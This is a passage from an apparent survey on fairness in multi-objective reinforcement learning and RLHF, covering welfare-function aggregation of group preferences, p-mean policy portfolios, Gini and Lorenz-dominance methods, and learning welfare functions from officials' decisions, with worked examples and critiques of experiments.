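Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge each person for the effect of their report on others. The charge is how much further the collective opinion is from everyone else's reports than it would have been if that person had not taken part. Honest reporting is then always in a person's interest. They suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or a company could adjust what it pays annotators. Either would be difficult with thousands of unpaid users.

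### Later welfare-based methods

Some later work tries to make MaxMin-RLHF more reliable. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF performs worse when one group provides far less data than another, as minorities usually do. The worst-off group then has the least accurate reward model, and taking the minimum makes training depend entirely on that model. The paper's method learns traits that the groups share, much as Park and colleagues do, so data from the majority can improve the minority's reward model. The method outperformed MaxMin-RLHF in almost all the paper's language experiments. *MPO* (2025) reports that training can be unstable when groups compete, and that maintaining several reward models during reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

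Other methods use functions between the average and the minimum. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a family like the p-means, with p no greater than 1, to combine several objectives for several groups. It distinguishes between meeting every group's requirements at once, which may be impossible when groups disagree, and maximising an aggregate across groups, which always has a solution but may leave someone dissatisfied.

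Two papers study federated training, in which groups keep their own data and a central server combines their rewards. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares an adaptive rule for combining rewards with taking their minimum, average or maximum. Taking the maximum could raise average performance while the worst-served group's results fell sharply. The adaptive rule gave the worst-served group better results than averaging did, with similar or greater equality between groups.

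*APPA* (2026) uses a function of the same form as W_α and gives more weight to groups whose past rewards were low. It switches to a plain average once a fairness index reaches 0.99. In one set of tests, the index was at least 0.999 at the end of training. However, the index is 1 whenever all groups get the same reward, even a low one, so a high score does not show that the model serves anyone well. The earlier comparison is more informative about this because it also includes the average and lowest alignment scores.

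*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loss of minority preferences begins with the reward model, before anyone applies a welfare function. Its method keeps different kinds of preference separate at that stage. In a controlled test without noise, accuracy rose from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Real comparisons contain mistakes, which make it harder to tell a minority view from an error.

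*LEMUR* (2026) learns from two simulated teachers who want different things from a running robot. It uses generalised Gini welfare to measure how well the best compromise serves both teachers, and reports a substantially higher score than PbMORL's. It does not train the robot to maximise Gini welfare, so the result provides little evidence about how well the measure works as a training objective.

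The economics survey says that some of the connections between RLHF and social choice are still only in preprints and are not settled practice. The experiments described here also involve few groups, and many use simulated people.

### Who is in the data

All these methods need comparisons that record who made them. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is one of the main public sources. According to Vamplew and colleagues, its participants come from a wider range of countries and cultures than those in other feedback datasets, and each item includes demographic information about the person who provided it. Participants rated seven attributes and weighed their importance: factuality, safety, values, fluency, diversity, creativity and helpfulness.

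A developer can therefore use the data to train a reward model for each demographic group, to cluster people by their ratings, or to treat the attributes as objectives, weighted for each person by the importance they stated. The last design relies on people's descriptions of their own priorities, which may not match the responses they choose.

The PRISM paper acknowledges that the dataset still lacks diversity. All the conversations are in English, and the participants are online workers. People who do not speak English or do not use online work platforms are missing, whatever weights a developer applies. Combining PRISM with other datasets could help, but Vamplew and colleagues warn that datasets often rate different or incompatible attributes.

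*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies welfare functions earlier, to decide whose feedback to collect next. Its method predicts how much additional data would improve the training signal for each type of person, then divides the collection effort to maximise welfare across types. The guarantee holds only if those predictions are correct, and the method assigns no effort to types of people who aren't already on its list.

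### Omitted and new stakeholders

A welfare function can't protect someone who has no entry in the reward vector. If the designer forgets a fourth district, taking every repair away from it doesn't change the welfare, as long as the other three districts are as well off as before. Language models have many stakeholders with no entry. The people who compare responses are often not the people who use the model, and neither group necessarily includes the people a response affects indirectly, such as the tenant when a landlord asks about eviction.

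To add an entry for someone who arrives after training, Park and colleagues propose keeping the shared features fixed and using the newcomer's comparisons to estimate only their k personal numbers. This takes far less data than learning a reward function from scratch, but it works only if the original participants were diverse enough to reveal every feature that matters to the newcomer. If none of them used a wheelchair, for example, the features may not capture accessibility.

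SVSL-P and MaxMin-RLHF can assign a newcomer to an existing cluster. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that SVSL-P needs more data from new people than methods that represent each user as a short list of numbers. Someone whose views fit no cluster still ends up in the closest one.

Adding a newcomer to the data does not change an already trained policy, but an agent with a coverage set can switch to another policy. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent by Harland and colleagues that does this for a single user. It watches the user's reaction after each action, and if they seem displeased, it apologises, revises its estimate of their preferences and selects another policy.

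When a single policy serves everybody, the effect of adding people to a cluster depends on W. Suppose a language model serves clusters of 900 and 100 people, and another 1,000 people join the smaller cluster. If W is the average over individuals, the smaller cluster's share of the weight rises from 10 to 55 per cent, and the best policy may change completely. If W is the minimum over clusters, the best policy stays the same.

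## Leaving the choice of welfare function open

Stakeholders who want different policies also have reason to want different welfare functions. District 1 gets the most repairs if W is the sum, which selects π₁, and district 3 does best if W is the minimum, which selects π₃. Once residents know which policy each function selects, they will argue about W based on the repairs their districts would get.

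Under p-mean welfare, even a small change in p, from 0.69 to 0.70, changes the best of the three policies from π₂ to π₁, which doubles district 1's repairs and cuts district 3's from six to two. The change is gradual if the designer allows mixtures of the policies. It would be hard to defend either value of p over the other, but at both values the two policies' scores differ by less than half a per cent, so both policies are nearly optimal. A designer can therefore compute a short list that contains a nearly optimal policy for every p, and let someone else choose from it.

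### A portfolio for every p

Kim and colleagues call such a list an α-approximate portfolio. Let W_p(π) be the p-mean welfare of policy π, and let W*_p be the highest p-mean welfare that any available policy achieves. For a number α between 0 and 1, a policy is α-approximate for p if

W_p(π) ≥ α · W*_p

A portfolio is α-approximate if it contains such a policy for every p from −∞ to 1. The definition applies to both expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns.

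For the crew, π₂ alone is a portfolio with α = 0.85. Its score relative to the best policy is lowest at the two ends of the range of p, where it achieves 26/30 = 0.87 of the best sum and 6/7 = 0.86 of the best minimum. For α = 0.9, π₂ alone isn't enough, but π₁ and π₃ together are, because for every p at least one of them is within 10 per cent of the best. That portfolio omits the policy with the highest Nash welfare, so meeting the definition doesn't guarantee that a portfolio includes the obvious compromise.

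Kim and colleagues' algorithm builds a portfolio from the lowest p upwards. With n stakeholders, it starts at p₀ = −ln n / ln(1/α). For negative p, the p-mean is at most n^(1/|p|) times the minimum, and at p₀ this factor equals 1/α. The best policy for p₀ is therefore α-approximate for every lower p, including −∞.

A line search then finds how far up the range the current policy π remains good enough:

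1. Set a to the current p and b to 1.
2. If W_a(π) ≥ α · W*_b, stop and return b.
3. Otherwise, let q be the midpoint of a and b. If W_a(π) ≥ √α · W*_q, move a up to q. If not, move b down to q. Return to line 2.

The algorithm adds the best policy for the returned b to the portfolio and searches again from there, until it reaches p = 1.

Line 2 checks only two values of p, but this is enough to cover all the values between them. No policy's p-mean falls as p rises, so the best achievable p-mean cannot fall either. For every q between a and b,

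W_q(π) ≥ W_a(π) ≥ α · W*_b ≥ α · W*_q

For the crew with α = 0.9, the search starts at p₀ ≈ −10.4, where π₃ is best. It stops when a is −1.86 and b is −0.43, because π₃ scores 7.62 at a, which is more than 0.9 times 8.18, the best score at b. At p = −0.43 the best policy is π₂, which remains good enough up to p = 0.82, where π₁ is best. The algorithm returns all three policies, although two would be enough. It guarantees a good enough portfolio, but not the smallest one.

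### The size of a portfolio

Kim and colleagues assume that every reward lies between two positive numbers, L and U, and call κ = U/L the condition number. Each search, except possibly the last, ends at a p where the best achievable welfare is at least 1/√α times what it was at the start. Over the whole range of p, the best achievable welfare can grow by a factor of at most κ. A portfolio of K policies therefore satisfies

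(1/α)^((K−1)/2) ≤ κ, and so K ≤ 1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/α)

The number of stakeholders does not appear in the bound. With κ = 100 and α = 0.9, the bound is 88 policies, far more than any of the experiments needed.

The crew's rewards are often zero, which violates the assumption. A modified argument works for the welfare of expected returns, since it requires only the ratio of the highest achievable average to the highest achievable minimum. For the crew's three policies, this ratio is 10/7, which limits the portfolio to seven policies at α = 0.9. If every policy leaves someone with nothing, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

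Finding W*_p for a new p means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, and each line search does this several times. Kim and colleagues offer two ways to reduce this work. The first is to start solving each problem from the previous solution, since they prove that the best policy for one p is nearly optimal for similar values of p.

The other is a heuristic with a fixed number of solver calls. It solves for a very low p and for p = 1, then repeatedly picks the gap between solved values that looks worst covered and solves for its midpoint. It judges a gap by comparing the score of the lower end's policy at the upper end with the best score there. For the crew, the heuristic would find π₃ at p = −10.4, π₁ at 1, π₃ again at −4.7 and π₂ at −1.9. Every call adds a policy, so none is used only for searching, but the heuristic does not guarantee any particular α.

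### Portfolios in three experiments

Kim and colleagues tested both methods on the 12 neighbourhood clusters after a disaster, the maternal-health programme and the taxi with four routes. For each value of p on a grid, they divided a portfolio's best score by the best available score, then took the lowest of these ratios. They compared the results with those for portfolios of the best policies for random values of p, and for portfolios of random policies.

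| | Policies | Portfolio algorithm | Its solver calls | Heuristic | Random p | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 1 | 0.706 | 2 | 0.885 | 0.647 | 0.534 |
| Disaster | 4 | 0.998 | 43 | 0.921 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Health | 3 | 0.982 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.929 | 0.589 |
| Health | 7 | 1.000 | 69 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.667 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 44 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Taxi | 8 | 0.87 | 118 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
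| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A few policies covered almost the whole range in all three cases. However, random policies are a weak comparison. In the health programme, three policies optimised for random values of p reached 0.929, so most of the improvement over random policies came from optimising for any p-mean. Choosing the values of p carefully mattered much more for the taxi, where policies optimised for random values never scored above 0.67.

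The taxi's portfolio of eight policies scored 0.87 even though the researchers had set α to 0.9. The guarantee assumes that the solver always finds the best policy, but the researchers trained the taxi with Welfare Q-learning, which is not certain to find it. They attribute the shortfall to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exact optima. The theory also requires strictly positive rewards, but the taxi gets 0 for moving and −10 for trying to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place.

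In all three experiments, the solver chose from a fixed set of finished policies. The disaster set had 10,000 policies, built from priorities such as the lowest income or the greatest unmet need, and the health set had 200. A ratio of 0.998 therefore means nearly as good as the best policy in the set, but there could be much better policies outside it.

Kim and colleagues intend decision-makers, such as the health organisation's staff, to make the final choice. They illustrate this with a portfolio of three policies and charts of how each affects women of different ages and education levels. The staff can compare these effects without thinking about p. But the women who receive the calls have no say, and whoever sets α influences which options the staff see. At α = 0.85, a designer could show the three districts only π₂.

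### Coverage sets for Gini welfare

A portfolio for the p-means may contain no good policy for someone who prefers generalised Gini welfare. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* covers the Gini family with an agent that takes the Gini weights as an input. The method relies on the claim that the convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every Gini function as well as for every weighted sum.

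The claim is true if the agent may mix policies at random, because mixtures of policies in the convex coverage set can reproduce the whole Pareto front. Without mixing, the claim can fail. In the earlier choice between (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), Gini weights of (0.9, 0.1) give scores of 1, 1 and 4, so the third policy is best, but every weighted sum ranks one of the other two above it. An agent that kept only the convex coverage set and could not randomise would score 1 instead of 4. The paper's proof fails here because it considers one ordering of the stakeholders at a time, and different orderings can lead to different policies.

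The paper proposes three algorithms:

- F-MDQ predicts a vector of future rewards for each action and chooses the action with the highest Gini welfare.
- FN-MDQ also takes the accrued reward into account.
- FNS-MDQ chooses its actions at random, with learned probabilities.

The tests covered the sea otter and abalone problem, a grid with three kinds of resource, and an online shop that chooses which of seven products to advertise. All three algorithms achieved higher Gini welfare than Envelope and two other methods that learn sets of policies, as expected, since those methods aren't designed for fairness. FNS-MDQ usually did best.

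More surprisingly, FNS-MDQ also matched or beat the other methods on hypervolume, a standard measure of how much of the space of outcomes a set of policies dominates. In the resource task it scored 24.4, compared with 17.5 for Envelope, the best competitor. In the advertising task both scored 10.6, and scores varied much more between training runs than between methods.

A further test in the conservation problem used weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) that the agents had not seen in training. The new algorithms kept the two species in better balance than Envelope did. However, Gini welfare requires weights sorted from largest to smallest, so (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) describe the same function.

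Whoever supplies the weights once the agent is in use makes the final choice, and has to express a view of fairness as a list of numbers. Inspecting the policies instead could take a while, since FNS-MDQ found about 36 undominated policies in the resource task and 51 in the advertising task.

### Lorenz dominance

A designer can also avoid picking a family of functions and rely only on monotonicity, symmetry and the transfer principle. All welfare functions that meet these axioms agree on some comparisons, which Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, use to narrow down the Pareto front. Sort the utilities from lowest to highest and add them up one by one:

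L(**u**) = (u₍₁₎, u₍₁₎ + u₍₂₎, …, u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₙ₎)

One vector Lorenz-dominates another if its L Pareto-dominates the other's L. The vectors that no other vector Lorenz-dominates make up the Lorenz front.

For the crew, the Lorenz vectors are the running totals from the discussion of the axioms, so none of the three policies dominates another and all three stay. Suppose a fourth policy has value (6, 5, 13). It is on the Pareto front because no other policy gives district 3 as much. But its Lorenz vector is (5, 11, 24), which is lower in every entry than π₂'s (6, 14, 26), so every W that meets the axioms ranks π₂ higher.

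Considering only the Lorenz front can greatly reduce the number of options. In an example that Michailidis and colleagues take from earlier work by Perny, Weng and others, the number of Pareto-optimal vectors doubles with each decision. If an agent decides ten times which of two people gets a reward, and the rewards are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, there are 1,024 possible results. The two people's rewards always add up to 1,023, so every result is Pareto optimal, but only (511, 512) and (512, 511) are on the Lorenz front. Michailidis and colleagues note that a Lorenz front can also grow exponentially in theory, though it is usually much smaller than the Pareto front.

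The Lorenz front can still contain very unequal results. In Michailidis and colleagues' example, (8, 0) and (3, 4) have Lorenz vectors (0, 8) and (3, 7). (3, 4) does not dominate (8, 0) because (8, 0) has the higher total, which is also why π₁ is not dominated. The "fairness guarantees" in the paper's title therefore rule out inequality that brings no gain in the total, but they do not limit how much inequality is allowed in exchange for a gain.

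For decision-makers who find Lorenz dominance too strict, Michailidis and colleagues add a parameter λ between 0 and 1 and compare the vectors

λ · (sorted utilities) + (1 − λ) · L(**u**)

At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1 it compares the sorted utilities directly, so (4, 2) dominates (1, 3), because 2 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 3. They prove that raising λ never removes a vector from the front, and that every front lies within the Pareto front. In the crew's case, π₂ dominates the fourth policy when λ is at most ⅔. Above that, the extra repair in the fourth policy's best-served district (13 against 12) has enough weight to keep that policy on the list.

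### Planning a transport line

Michailidis and colleagues use this criterion to train Lorenz Conditioned Networks (LCNs), which they adapted from Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCNs). In both methods, one neural network takes the current state, a desired return vector and a desired number of remaining steps, and outputs a probability for each action. It learns by imitating stored runs that achieved the desired returns. To find better runs, the agent picks an undominated return from its store, raises it slightly and gives it to the network as the new desired return.

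The store has limited space, so the agent has to delete some runs. A PCN keeps those close to the Pareto front, while an LCN keeps those close to the Lorenz front. Both penalise runs whose returns are too similar to those of other runs. Two variants of LCN measure closeness to a single target instead. LCN-Redist takes the run with the highest total and divides the total equally, so a run worth (24, 4, 2) would give a target of (10, 10, 10). LCN-Mean uses the average of all the undominated returns as its target.

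In the main experiments, an agent lays out a public transport line on a grid map of a city, one cell at a time. The Xi'an map has 841 cells and a line of 20 steps, and the Amsterdam map has 1,645 cells and a line of 10. The researchers sorted the cells by average house price into between two and ten equal groups, each with its own objective. A group's reward is the additional share of its travel demand that each new section of the line meets. Nothing in the simulation is random, so repeating the actions of a stored run would give exactly the same returns. In a less predictable environment, a stored run's high return might be due to luck.

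In Xi'an, LCN beat PCN and GPI-LS, a method for convex coverage sets, for every number of groups tested when scored on total reward multiplied by one minus the Gini index. This measure is a form of Gini welfare, which suits LCN. GPI-LS was also trained for only 30,000 steps, whereas its developers had used more than 200,000 for large problems.

The results on measures that ignore fairness are more informative. PCN had the higher hypervolume with up to four groups, but LCN scored higher with more, and PCN's score fell sharply with more than seven. This is probably because of the number of policies each network has to learn. PCN's set grew from fewer than ten policies with three groups to more than 60 with ten groups, while LCN's stayed below ten throughout. LCN-Redist gave the best results across different weighted sums when there were more than five groups, but with that many groups its set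 grew nearly as large as PCN's.

Michailidis and colleagues let a decision-maker pick the final line from the learned set. They recommend LCN-Redist to those who want a wide range of fair options, and LCN or LCN-Mean to those who want a short list. A planner may find ten lines on a map easier to discuss with residents than ten values of p. Someone still has to set λ before training, and lines trained with λ = 0 and λ = 1 from the same starting cell served quite different areas, though they ran in a similar direction.

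### Learning the function from past decisions

Officials may have followed a welfare function without ever writing it down. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) ask whether an algorithm can recover that function from the officials' decisions, such as which schools and restaurants to close during the Covid-19 pandemic. They assume that the function is a weighted p-mean and that each option's utilities are known. The algorithm has to find p and, if they are unknown, the stakeholders' weights.

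Suppose an official gives the three districts equal weight and chooses π₂ over π₁ and π₃. Then p is between about −2.4 and 0.69, and further decisions would narrow the range. If the weights are unknown, a single decision reveals much less. An official who chose π₁ might be maximising the total number of repairs, or might be maximising Nash welfare with a weight of 0.6 for district 1 and 0.2 for each of the others.

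Pardeshi and colleagues prove that, for n stakeholders, the number of comparisons needed grows only like log n when the stakeholders' weights are known, and like n log n when they are not. If an official picks the wrong option with probability ρ, the number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 for an error rate of 10 per cent and 25 for a rate of 40 per cent. Pardeshi and colleagues also study a more realistic case in which officials make more mistakes when two options have similar welfare.

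Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm with data from a US non-profit that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how 18 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff members valued sending a donation to each of hundreds of organisations. Pardeshi and colleagues chose p and the weights, generated noisy judgments from them, and checked whether the algorithm could recover both. Its estimates improved with more judgments and less noise. When the judgments were comparisons and p was −1.62, its estimates of p varied more, probably because changing a negative p alters few comparisons.

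The experiment shows that the algorithm can find a welfare function when one exists, but it used no real decisions, so it does not show that any real official follows a p-mean. One of the chosen values, p = 2.72, is above 1 and so violates the transfer principle. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that real estimates of utility contain errors, which their theory does not cover.

If a designer trains an agent on the recovered function, past officials have in effect made the final choice, perhaps without knowing it. Any bias in their decisions would carry over to the agent. Pardeshi and colleagues also suggest using the function to understand an official's priorities, which leaves more room for disagreement. A rough estimate of p could also be useful. If past decisions show only that p lies between −1 and 0.5, the designer needs a portfolio for only that range, and π₂ would be enough for the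 crew.

### Adjusting to users' reactions

People can also correct a policy after seeing how it behaves. QFair changes a finished policy's behaviour during use, but the designer must fix W first. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail an agent that switches between trained policies according to a user's reactions.

For a new user, the agent starts with a default policy and uses signals such as facial expressions or tone of voice to estimate which objective caused any displeasure. One suggested formula multiplies the strength of the reaction by the gap between each objective's reward and an ideal level. The agent can then jump to the policy that best fits its new estimate of the user's preferences, or move to a neighbouring policy on the Pareto front. Moving to a neighbouring policy makes its behaviour more predictable but slows down large corrections.

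The paper describes a framework but reports no experiments, so its central assumption, that an agent can tell from a frown which objective it has neglected, is untested. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that the agent corrects itself only after it has behaved badly, and they suggest that it should also explain itself and make amends. Users may change their own behaviour before the agent corrects itself, so the correction can already be out of date. The researchers argue that some correction will always be necessary because no system can know a new user's preferences with certainty.

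A single user makes the final choice through their reactions, although they never see the alternatives. The agent can serve several users in turn by storing a preferred policy for each. But the repair crew needs one policy for three districts at the same time. If it follows π₂, residents of district 1 will be displeased because they prefer π₁, and those of district 3 because they prefer π₃. The agent would need a rule for weighing their reactions against each other, which is another welfare function, and the agent would ignore anyone whose reactions it could not observe.
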